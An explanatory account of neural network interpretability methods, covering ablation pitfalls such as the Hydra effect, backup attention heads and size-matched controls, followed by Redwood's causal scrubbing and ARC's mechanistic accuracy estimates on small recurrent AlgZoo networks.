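In one of the networks, removing a second component repaired a task that removing the first had broken. Without one attention head, the network gave a specific wrong answer to 93% of the queries that showed the key itself, but still answered 96% of the substitute queries correctly. When Khemais also removed the MLP in the same layer, accuracy on the queries that showed the key returned to 99.7%, but the network gave a specific wrong answer to 98% of the substitute queries.

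### The Hydra effect

Some networks compensate for an ablation, meaning that other components change their behaviour. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in the preprint *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a transformer with 7 billion parameters. They used prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that a named athlete plays, and measured how much each layer directly added to the logit (the raw score that a model converts into a probability) of the most likely next word. They then replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the later layers' direct contributions again.

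If nothing compensated, ablating a layer should lower the logit by about as much as that layer had directly contributed, or by more if later layers also depended on it. For most layers, the logit fell by less. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. When middle layers were ablated, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches components off, but this model had been trained without it.

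Some of that 70% comes from late MLPs rather than from backups taking over. These MLPs normally lower the logit of the favoured word, and they lower it less after an ablation. Suppose an attention layer adds 10 to a logit and a later MLP subtracts 70% of whatever that layer added, for a net contribution of 3. Removing the attention layer then lowers the logit by 3 instead of 10, although no other component has replaced it. In the model, the MLPs' share of the response grew with depth, and at layer 23 of 32 they accounted for almost all of it.

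#### Finding a dormant backup

In the preprint *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) developed tests for backups in GPT-2 small, using the two-name sentences described earlier. Three attention heads normally help write the correct name. Removing all three lowered the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads increased their contribution from 0.57 to 1.68.

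To find such backups, Gong and colleagues remove each candidate head $u$ twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the main heads $S$. They score it by

$$\text{growth}(u) = E(u \text{ removed after } S) - E(u \text{ removed alone}),$$

where $E$ is the size of the resulting change in the model's outputs. When they ranked heads by this growth, the AUROC for identifying the eight known backups was 0.94. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone gave 0.60, not much better than guessing.

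In a second test, the researchers checked whether the backups' response preserves the behaviour. They removed the main heads and held the candidate backups at their values from the intact model, which prevented them from responding. Holding the eight top-ranked heads lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 ± 0.37 for eight random heads.

In the two-unit example, both tests would correctly find no repair. Removing the second unit lowers the sum by 1 whether or not the first is present, so its growth score is zero, and freezing it at its original value changes nothing. The growth score is less reliable outside the well-studied circuit. It agreed in direction with the freezing test in eleven of twelve comparisons covering four kinds of attention head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

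#### Repair between time steps

Those results come from transformers, but a simple recurrent memory can also recover after a unit is ablated. Suppose a network stores one bit in two units, and each unit becomes 1 if the sum of both at the previous step exceeded 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If a researcher sets the first unit to zero once when the state is (1, 1), the state becomes (0, 1) and returns to (1, 1) at the next step. If the researcher holds the first unit at zero, it can't recover, but the second unit still stores the bit.

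Clearing both units erases the bit only if they are cleared at the same step. If the researcher clears the first after step 2 and the second after step 3, the first recovers before the second is cleared, and the bit survives. A joint ablation in a recurrent network must therefore specify which components to remove and when to remove each one.

### Controls for general damage

The opposite mistake is to treat a large drop in performance as evidence of a component's specific role. The edit may have disrupted the network more generally, as silencing cells in the finely balanced fly-compass networks might. A matched control shows how much damage a comparable edit does when it is unrelated to the proposed role.

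The control should change the state by the same amount as the ablation. Suppose replacing a three-unit component with its average changes its values by (3, 0, −1). Shuffling this change could give (−1, 3, 0), and reversing some of its signs could give (−3, 0, −1). Both have the same length as the original change but no longer match what the component computed. The comparison between 37 path channels and 37 others in the Sokoban network matched only the number of channels, which doesn't guarantee changes of equal size. Even two standard ablations of the same component can differ in size. Replacing its value with one from a random input typically changes the state about $\sqrt{2}$ times as much as replacing it with the mean, because both the old value and the new one vary around that mean.

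It also helps to match variance. For a subspace, this means removing directions along which the state varies about as much as it does in the target, rather than random directions like those in the sentiment GRU's control. Reversing the signs of the ablation's changes helps because every unit still changes by as much as in the real ablation, whereas shuffling the changes across units can give a large change to a unit that normally varies little.

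The control should also act at the same place and time step as the edit being tested, because a small edit just before a recurrent network makes a decision may do more harm than a large one afterwards.

Gong and colleagues tested whether their backups respond to the loss of the main heads in particular or to damage in general. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, damage to the task and size of the change to the output. The AUROC for finding the backups was about 0.94 when they removed the main heads and 0.40 when they removed the matched sets instead. The backups were therefore responding to the loss of specific heads.

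Testing the edited network on a second task can also reveal general damage. Gong and colleagues removed the main heads together with eight others and measured how much the model's predictions on unrelated text changed, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The change was 0.14 when the eight were the heads whose effects grew most after the main heads were removed, and 0.47 when they were the heads with the largest effects after that removal. Ranking by effect size had evidently selected heads that also matter for other text. A double dissociation is a stricter version of this test.

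### What remained after the control in MambaVision

MambaVision classifies images using both Mamba blocks and attention blocks. In the preprint *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) replaced each block's output with its average and tested the model on 50,000 images. They repeated each ablation with the same change shuffled across the block's channels, and averaged the results over ten shuffles.

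The ordinary ablations seemed to rank the blocks clearly. In the smallest model, which has six attention blocks, six Mamba blocks and an accuracy of 82.2%, removing an attention block lowered accuracy by 0.49 percentage points on average, and removing a Mamba block lowered it by 0.18. Of all the single-block removals, removing the attention block L2B4 lowered accuracy the most.

| Blocks removed | Accuracy lost in the real ablation | Accuracy lost in the shuffled control |
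|---|---|---|
| L2B4 (attention) | 1.13 points | 1.29 points |
| L3B3 (attention) | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| All six Mamba blocks | 3.90 | 1.80 |
| All six attention blocks | 20.58 | 7.81 |

The shuffled changes largely reproduced the single-block ranking, and L3B3 was the only one of the twelve blocks where the real ablation did significantly more damage than the control. Averaged over all blocks, real and shuffled damage differed by 0.016 points, and the 90% interval was well inside the 0.10-point margin that Kousar and Zia had set before the main runs. Reversing signs instead of shuffling led to the same conclusion.

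Most of the ranking therefore reflects how sensitive the network is at each block's position. A change at an attention block lowered the score by 0.58 points, while a change of about the same relative size at a Mamba block lowered it by 0.08. This doesn't show that attention blocks are inherently more sensitive, because MambaVision always places them after the Mamba blocks within a stage.

The control can detect a block's specific contribution when that contribution is large. In DeiT-Small, an image transformer, real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than shuffled ones. The difference looks small in MambaVision partly because ablating a single block does so little damage. As a share of total damage, the difference in MambaVision was about as large as in Swin-T, another image transformer, and much smaller than in DeiT-Small.

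Equal damage from the real ablation and the shuffled change doesn't prove that a block's content is unused, either. The real ablation may remove useful information while the shuffled change adds a misleading signal. In DeiT-Small's first layer, shuffling caused a loss of 10.1 points, and the real ablation caused a loss of only 1.4.

The group ablations show that the blocks' content does matter. Removing all the attention blocks did about seven times as much damage as the separate removals added together, and removing all the Mamba blocks did nearly four times as much. The group controls in the table used the same shuffle for all the blocks in a stage, so changes that reinforced one another in the real ablation still did so in the control. These controls did less than half the damage of the real ablations, though for pairs of blocks, such controls reproduced most of the extra damage. The single-block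 ablations missed redundancy that became clear when the researchers removed a whole group.

Kousar and Zia found the same problem when they tested Mamba's recurrent update. They fixed Δ, B and C at average values so that the update no longer depended on the input. This lowered the score by at most 0.23 points when done in one block, but by 1.14 when done in all six. To check that the method could reveal a dependence on the input, they applied it to a language Mamba copying random sequences, and accuracy fell from 19% to zero. A positive control like this makes a small effect elsewhere more informative because it rules out an ineffective intervention.

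### How the measure can change the conclusion

In the two-unit example, removing one unit leaves accuracy unchanged but halves the sum, so a researcher who measured the sum would have seen that each unit contributes. The choice of measure can also make the opposite difference. Suppose a model gives logits to the correct answer, a rival answer and an unrelated third answer:

| Condition | Logits | Answer | Loss on the correct answer | Correct minus rival |
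|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4, 0, 0 | Correct | 0.04 | 4 |
| Component A removed | 2, 0, 0 | Correct | 0.24 | 2 |
| Component B removed | 4, 0, 6 | Wrong | 2.13 | 4 |

Only B matters if we measure accuracy, while only A matters if we measure the logit difference. The loss is sensitive to both, but it also changes when a model becomes more or less confident without changing how it ranks the answers.

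Removing block L3B3 from MambaVision lowered accuracy by 0.23 points but raised the average log-probability of the correct class, so the block helps accuracy but hurts log-probability. Kousar and Zia also recorded where the correct class ranked among all 1,000 classes. Real and shuffled ablations of L3B3 changed this rank by similar small amounts, which suggests that the difference in log-probability was mainly a change in confidence.

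### An order for the experiments

Before running any ablations, a careful experimenter would choose the measures, decide how small an effect counts as negligible and confirm on a known case that the intervention works. To test whether a group of units stores a bit, the experiments could then go in this order:

1. **Single ablations.** Remove each unit once, then hold it at its replacement value over a window of steps. If the bit survives the first but not the second, the network can probably rebuild that unit's value.
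2. **Joint ablations.** Remove units together at the same step and compare the damage with the sum of their separate effects. A network with 128 units has 8,128 pairs, so the explanation has to suggest which groups to try. If the joint damage is much larger than the sum, freeze the remaining units at their original values after a single ablation to see whether they were compensating or already held a copy.
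3. **Control ablations.** Repeat both kinds of ablation with changes matched for size, variance, position and time, and test a second task. Use several random controls, because one can mislead. In the largest MambaVision model, three blocks seemed to make a specific contribution when Kousar and Zia used one shuffle, but not when they used ten.
4. **Patching.** Copy the bit in both directions, first into one unit and then into the whole group. If the units are redundant as in the two-unit example, copying a 1 into one unit of (0, 0) will change the output, but copying a 0 into one unit of (1, 1) will not. Copying a 0 into both units at once will.

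## Scoring a whole explanation

The tests so far examine one unit, subspace or connection at a time. An explanation of a whole network contains many claims, and each could pass its own test while together they leave out much of what the network does. To score the whole explanation, Redwood Research proposes scrambling everything irrelevant according to the explanation and measuring how much of the network's performance remains. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes checking whether someone can use the explanation to calculate the network's accuracy without running it on examples.

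### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022), a post from Redwood Research, set out the first method. As in causal abstraction, an explanation consists of a simple program and a map from the program's variables to parts of the network. If a variable has the same value on two inputs, the corresponding part of the network should be interchangeable between them. If no variable corresponds to a part, it should be possible to replace that part's value with its value from any other input. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as it can in a single run.

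To apply it to a recurrent network, a researcher unrolls the network, treating the state at each step as a separate node that depends on the previous state and the current input. Take the running-maximum pair, the explanation "the state stores the largest number so far", and the sequence 3, 5, 1. The procedure works backwards from the output:

1. The output depends on the state after step 3, when the maximum is 5. The researcher draws another sequence with a maximum of 5 after three steps, such as 5, 2, 4.
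2. That sequence's final state depends on its last input, 4, and on its state after step 2, when its maximum is 5. The researcher keeps the 4 and draws a new sequence with a maximum of 5 after two steps, such as 2, 5, 9.
3. The new sequence's state after step 2 depends on its second input, 5, and on its state after step 1, when its maximum is 2. Only a sequence that starts with 2 will match.
4. The network now computes its states from these pieces, which are 2, 5 and 4. It passes through (0, 2), (2, 3) and (5, 0) and outputs 5, the same as on the original sequence.

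The pair passes, but so would any other network that outputs the maximum correctly. When the explanation treats the whole state as one variable, the scrubbed run is an ordinary run on a new sequence with the same maximum, so it tests the network's behaviour but not its mechanism.

The test becomes informative when the explanation assigns different roles to different parts of the state. Suppose it claims that unit A stores the maximum and unit B is irrelevant. The researcher may then take B's final value from any sequence, such as 1, 2, 9, where B ends at 7. If A holds 5, the output is 12 instead of the 5 expected under this explanation. In the correct explanation, A stores the maximum one step earlier and B stores the amount by which the latest input exceeds it. To get an output of 5 when A holds 5, the researcher has to take A from a run where the earlier maximum was 5 and B from a run where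 the last input added nothing.

Dividing the state also means the test needs much more computation, because the procedure follows every path from the output back to the inputs. If two units each depend on both units at the previous step, the number of paths doubles at every step and reaches 1,024 after ten steps. With sixteen fully connected units, it reaches about a trillion in the same ten steps. One of the researchers at Redwood Research confirmed, in reply to a reader's question, that the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

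### What 86% recovered means

The usual score compares the scrubbed network's loss with the intact network's loss and with a chance baseline. If the intact network has a loss of 0.2, chance gives 2.3 and the scrubbed network has 0.5, then

$$\text{recovered loss} = \frac{2.3 - 0.5}{2.3 - 0.2} = \frac{1.8}{2.1} \approx 86\%.$$

A network that guesses evenly among ten answers has a loss of 2.3. A loss of 0.2 means the network typically gives the correct answer a probability of 82%, and a loss of 0.5 means 61%. So an explanation can score 86% even when the network's confidence in the correct answer falls substantially.

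The score also depends on the baseline. Redwood's researchers used the loss after shuffling the correct labels among the inputs. For a confident network, this is higher than the loss from giving every label equal probability. If that baseline were 6 in the example, the same scrubbed network would recover 95%.

Their own experiments used small transformers, one of which classified strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. According to the explanation, two attention heads check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and contains equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. That claim and an account of how the first two heads work together recovered 88% of the loss. With an account of the third head instead, the figure was 84%, and with all the claims combined it was 72%. The most detailed version allowed the most swaps and could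 combine as many as 51 inputs in one run.

The other experiment tested induction, in which a model that has seen B follow A predicts B when A appears again. The standard account of the attention heads responsible recovered only 35%. The researchers then revised the account so that the heads could compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and information could flow through more pathways, and the score rose to 86%. Some of that gain came from describing the heads better, but each added pathway also removed some of the swaps that could have lowered the score, so the increase doesn't measure improved understanding alone.

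Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, wrote some months later that he regretted thinking he knew how to interpret these scores. He would have been sympathetic to the view that an explanation that scored 95% was basically correct, but he could not say whether one that scored 50% was mostly right with some details missing or mostly wrong.

### How a wrong explanation can score well

A researcher can most easily get a score of 100% by claiming nothing specific. If the explanation is that every part of the state depends on every part of the input, the procedure can't make any swaps, so the scrubbed network is identical to the original. A score therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how much the explanation allowed the procedure to change.

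A false explanation can also score 100% because its errors cancel. Suppose a network reports the maximum correctly for short sequences and always fails on long ones, and a test set contains equal numbers of each for every maximum, so the network's accuracy is 50%. To test the explanation that it computes the maximum for all sequences, a researcher swaps final states between sequences with the same maximum. Every sequence now has a 50% chance of receiving a state from a short one. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50% on short sequences and rises from 0% to 50% on long ones, so overall accuracy stays at 50%. Scoring the two groups separately would reveal the mistake.

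Scrubbing can even improve a network by breaking up errors that normally occur together. Suppose two errors enter a network at different points and are always equal, either both +1 or both −1. They add up to +2 or −2, so the squared error is always 4. If the explanation ignores these errors, the procedure draws them from separate runs, so they cancel half the time and the average squared error drops to 2. This gain can hide damage that the explanation should account for.

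Redwood Research gives a related case from GPT-2, in which some attention heads work against the heads that write the correct name. This opposition helps only on inputs where the usual rule doesn't apply. On a dataset where the rule always applies, an explanation that leaves out the opposing heads will seem to account for more of the performance than it does.

Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish between features that coincide in the test data. If every test sequence is increasing, for example, the latest input is always the largest so far, so scrubbing cannot show whether a network stores the maximum or the latest input.

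The paper that introduced the method acknowledges these limits and states that the method is not guaranteed to reject a hypothesis that is false or incomplete in important ways. It also notes that the method swaps values only between inputs on which the program's variables match exactly. This seriously restricts its use on networks like ARC's, which read random real numbers, because two random sequences almost never have exactly the same maximum. A researcher can get around this by constructing matching sequences, for instance by keeping the maximum and redrawing the smaller numbers.

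To catch false passes, they propose an adversary who may add detail to the explanation wherever that changes the score most. In the example with the two errors, the adversary would require both to be drawn from the same run, and the squared error would return to 4. A change this large shows that the original explanation left out something important.

Interchange interventions fill one of the remaining gaps. A reader of the post pointed out that causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the output unchanged, and never compares the network's output with the program's. In the short-and-long example, an interchange intervention would quickly show that the network doesn't output the maximum of a long sequence.

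### Calculating the accuracy

ARC proposes a different standard for explaining a trained network. The explanation should yield a mechanistic estimate, which is a prediction of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights. Running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers also estimates its accuracy, but this estimate is inductive and doesn't explain the result.

A mechanistic estimate can be very crude. If a network has to pick one of ten positions, someone who knows nothing else might estimate its accuracy at 10%. A better one follows the network's computation. Suppose the running-maximum pair reads two numbers from a standard normal distribution, and the question is what it will output on average:

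- After the first number, the stored maximum is that number or zero, whichever is larger. Its average is exactly 0.399 and its variance 0.341.
- At the second step, unit B takes the new number minus the stored maximum. This difference has an average of −0.399 and a variance of 1.341. If it were normally distributed, its average after ReLU would be 0.290.
- The estimated output is 0.399 + 0.290 = 0.689.

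The true average is 0.681. The stored maximum is exactly zero half the time, so the difference isn't quite normal and the estimate is slightly off. Even so, sampling would need about 7,800 random sequences to have an expected squared error this small.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* uses an extreme case to show that deductive estimation excludes generalizing from samples. Suppose an explanation gives no reason to expect an average output other than 0, but the estimator checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would conclude that the average is 1, but a mechanistic estimator should count those 100 outputs and still assume an average of 0 for the remaining inputs, because it has no structural reason to think the 100 are representative. To change that estimate, the explanation would have to show why the network outputs 1 on the other inputs too.

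#### Squared error for a given amount of computation

ARC judges these estimates in two ways. The practical one compares them with sampling. Let $p$ be the true accuracy and $\hat p$ the estimate. An estimator that uses about as much computation as $n$ runs of the network should satisfy

$$(\hat p - p)^2 \le \frac{p(1-p)}{n},$$

where the right-hand side is the expected squared error from $n$ random samples. For a network with an accuracy of 95.3%, 10,000 samples typically come within about 0.2 percentage points. An explanation that needs the same amount of computation has to do at least as well.

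ARC conjectures that this is always possible with a suitable explanation no longer than roughly the network's own description, and calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle. An explanation could satisfy the version stated here just by containing the number 95.3%. The full principle prevents this by varying part of the input at random and requiring one explanation to give good estimates on average across all the variations. For its small networks, ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy considerably, then checking whether the method's estimates change with it.

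#### Surprise accounting

The second standard, surprise accounting, measures, in bits, how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. An event with probability $q$ counts as $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, so finding that a weight has the needed sign adds 1 bit, and finding that two numbers agree to within 1 part in 2,048 adds 11. The total is the surprise of the facts that the explanation relies on plus whatever surprise remains about the network's accuracy given the explanation.

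ARC says that we fully understand a network when this total is no greater than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting it. Training searches for weights that perform well, and this search can make some unlikely facts true. If an explanation relies on more coincidences than the search could have produced, some of the network's structure is missing from the explanation.

### Ten parameters

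ARC applied both standards to its *AlgZoo* networks. The ones it has studied longest take a sequence of random numbers and identify the position of the second-largest. They are plain ReLU networks without constant terms and output one score per position.

The smallest has two units and reads two numbers. A version that ARC built by hand shows the method it learned:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

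On the inputs 3 and 5, the state goes from (3, 0) to (2, 0) and the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. On 5 and 3, the state ends at (0, 2) and the scores swap. The first unit ends with the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and the second unit ends with the amount by which the first number exceeds the second.

In the trained network, the weights have this pattern of signs but different sizes, so the explanation has to show that the sizes work. The ReLUs divide the plane of possible inputs into six wedges. Inside each wedge, the second position's score minus the first's is

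$$a_1 x_1 - a_2 x_2,$$

with both coefficients positive. This difference should be positive exactly when $x_1$ is larger. In four of the wedges, it is enough for a particular one of the coefficients to be the larger. The other two wedges straddle the line $x_1 = x_2$, so there the coefficients have to be almost equal, and they match to within about 1 part in 2,048.

The error rate follows from that mismatch. It tilts the network's decision boundary away from the line $x_1 = x_2$ by about half of 1/2,048 of a radian. The network errs in the two thin slices between them, which together take up a fraction

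$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2{,}048} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

of all directions. With normally distributed inputs every direction is equally likely, so this is also the error rate, and it is very close to the rate that ARC measured. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

| What the explanation checks | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 bits |
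| Which coefficient is larger in 4 wedges | 4 bits |
| That the coefficients match to within 1 part in 2,048 in 2 wedges | 22 bits |
| Total | 40 bits |

Almost no surprise remains after these checks, because the calculation is nearly exact. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the optimization that selected this network, since making the coefficients nearly equal probably took some optimization, but it has not measured that amount. The squared-error result is therefore better supported than the claim of full understanding, although both look reasonable for a network this small.

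### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking regions one by one does not scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length. The surprise would soon exceed the number of bits needed to write down the weights, which is an upper limit on how much optimization could have selected them.

The next network has four units and 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries among the weights to treat groups of regions together, and produced two estimates that use different amounts of computation. These roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is about the first. The analysis also led to an improved, hand-built version that is 99.99% accurate.

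The network with sixteen units reads ten numbers, has 432 parameters and is 95.3% accurate. It contains the running-maximum pair from the beginning of this account, in which ARC numbers A as neuron 2 and B as neuron 4. Three more neurons take almost all their input from this pair and from one another. Neuron 7 computes the largest number so far. Neurons 6 and 1 compute what ARC calls leave-one-out maxima, each of which is the largest number so far, ignoring one input. All three neurons store these values minus the latest input. After the sequence 3, 5, 1, they hold:

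| Neuron | Input it leaves out | Stored value | Stored value plus the latest input, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | None | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | The one before the latest (5) | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | The one two before the latest (3) | 4 | 5 |

Leaving out the 3 doesn't change the maximum, but leaving out the 5 lowers it to 3, the second-largest number. A complete set of these features would therefore give the position of the largest number and the value of the second-largest. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten features and reaches 99% accuracy.

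But the handmade network needs 22 units and the trained one has only 16, so the trained network can't be a simple copy. Most of its other eleven neurons have dense connections, and ARC has not matched them to anything in the handmade version. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, with errors that grow as the neurons become more complicated. ARC therefore has no adequate estimate of the accuracy, and says that an estimate as good as sampling would be a major research breakthrough. It has published the problem as an open challenge.

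### Readers' attempts on the largest network

Two readers responded to the challenge in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's post. The first modelled the activity of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 as a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. This model explained 99.2% of the variance overall, but only about 95% on some subsets.

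This accurately describes what four neurons contain, but the reader said it falls far short of ARC's standard. He could only partly explain how the weights produce this activity and had not examined most of the other neurons. He also didn't know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number, which is the answer it has to give, and a fit to the neurons' values cannot explain that.

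The second reader, Keane, found that removing almost any neuron sharply reduced accuracy. In a large network, ablation can separate components that matter from those that don't, but here it barely helped him divide the network into parts. He learned more by simplifying the input. When he set every number except the largest two to zero, accuracy rose to 100%.

He then described how the state follows a spiral over time and the readout converts its angle into the answer, a position. A second signal, about a quarter as strong, corrects the result according to whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. In reply, ARC asked him to use this to estimate accuracy, deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them.

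Keane made some progress by finding that the pattern of active ReLUs is fairly stable after a large input. Once that pattern is known, each later step is a matrix multiplication, so he could combine the steps into one matrix for each pair of positions. The leading eigenvalues of these matrices have sizes between 0.76 and 1.05 when the largest number comes first, and between 1.37 and 2.91 when it comes second, so differences in the state grow in the second case.

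He wasn't sure that he had followed the brief, and his comments contain no estimate of accuracy. His formula for the final state includes only the two largest numbers, and the network makes no mistakes when it reads only those, so all its errors must involve the eight numbers the formula leaves out. An estimate based on the formula alone would be 100%, which is 4.7 percentage points too high. Testing the network on about 20 random sequences would give an equally good estimate. A better estimate would require working out how the smaller numbers disturb the state and how often this changes the answer.

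### Progress since then

No solution for the 432-parameter network appears to have been published by October 2026. ARC's main advance has been with untrained networks, whose weights are random. The preprint *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports, with theory and experiments, that a method without sampling beats random sampling on wide feedforward networks at initialization.

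As the Alignment Research Center (ARC) outlined it earlier, the approach extends the calculation for the running-maximum pair. It tracks averages, variances and correlations among several units from layer to layer, and keeps more of these statistics when more computation is available. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve these methods, notes that they break down as networks get deeper. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promises at least $100,000 in prizes, but this contest also concerns random feedforward networks. AIcrowd says the ultimate goal is methods for trained networks, which it calls "remarkably hard".

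The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random feedforward ones, because they use the same weights at every step. This may be because effects that tend to cancel across independent layers can build up when the weights repeat. For example, if ten linear layers of one unit each have independent standard normal weights, the product of the weights averages zero, but if one such weight $w$ is used ten times, the product is $w^{10}$, which averages 945. ARC thinks solving the random recurrent case might be major progress on the general problem.

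### Whether the standard is too strict

ARC demands so much because it thinks researchers have put too little work into fully understanding slightly complicated networks. Large language models can easily do the *AlgZoo* tasks, so anyone hoping to understand such a model completely should first be able to understand a network with a few hundred parameters. ARC also wants to estimate the probability of failures too rare to find by sampling. Suppose a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to see one failure. Someone who knows the structure can instead estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results, but a partial explanation that missed the independence would not help.

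But many uses of an explanation don't require an estimate of its accuracy. The partial account of the Sokoban network was enough for researchers to make the network solve larger boards. ARC's partial accounts led to handmade networks that outperform the trained ones. Shlegeris came to think that very faithful explanations of anything beyond toy networks are infeasible, and that researchers should judge their methods by how well they perform on practical tasks. Another reader of Redwood Research's post worried that causal scrubbing is too strict about what counts as a circuit.

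Success on a practical task is imperfect evidence for an explanation, because an edit can work for reasons that the explanation gets wrong. For example, the Sokoban repair worked best when the researchers strengthened connections that their explanation had not singled out.

The Alignment Research Center's standard also doesn't measure human understanding. The center expects that a full explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, because it is meant to guide an algorithm. The leave-one-out maxima are incomplete, but they could be more useful to someone who wants to know what a hidden state stores than an unreadable calculation that gives exactly 95.3%.

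Researchers can test a partial explanation quantitatively if it predicts the effects of particular edits instead of the accuracy of the whole network. In the 432-parameter network, for example, a researcher could set the weight from B to A to zero. According to ARC's description of the five neurons, A should then stay near zero on every sequence, and neuron 6 should respond only to the latest input. Measuring how far neuron 6 departs from that prediction would score this part of the explanation without an account of the other eleven neurons.
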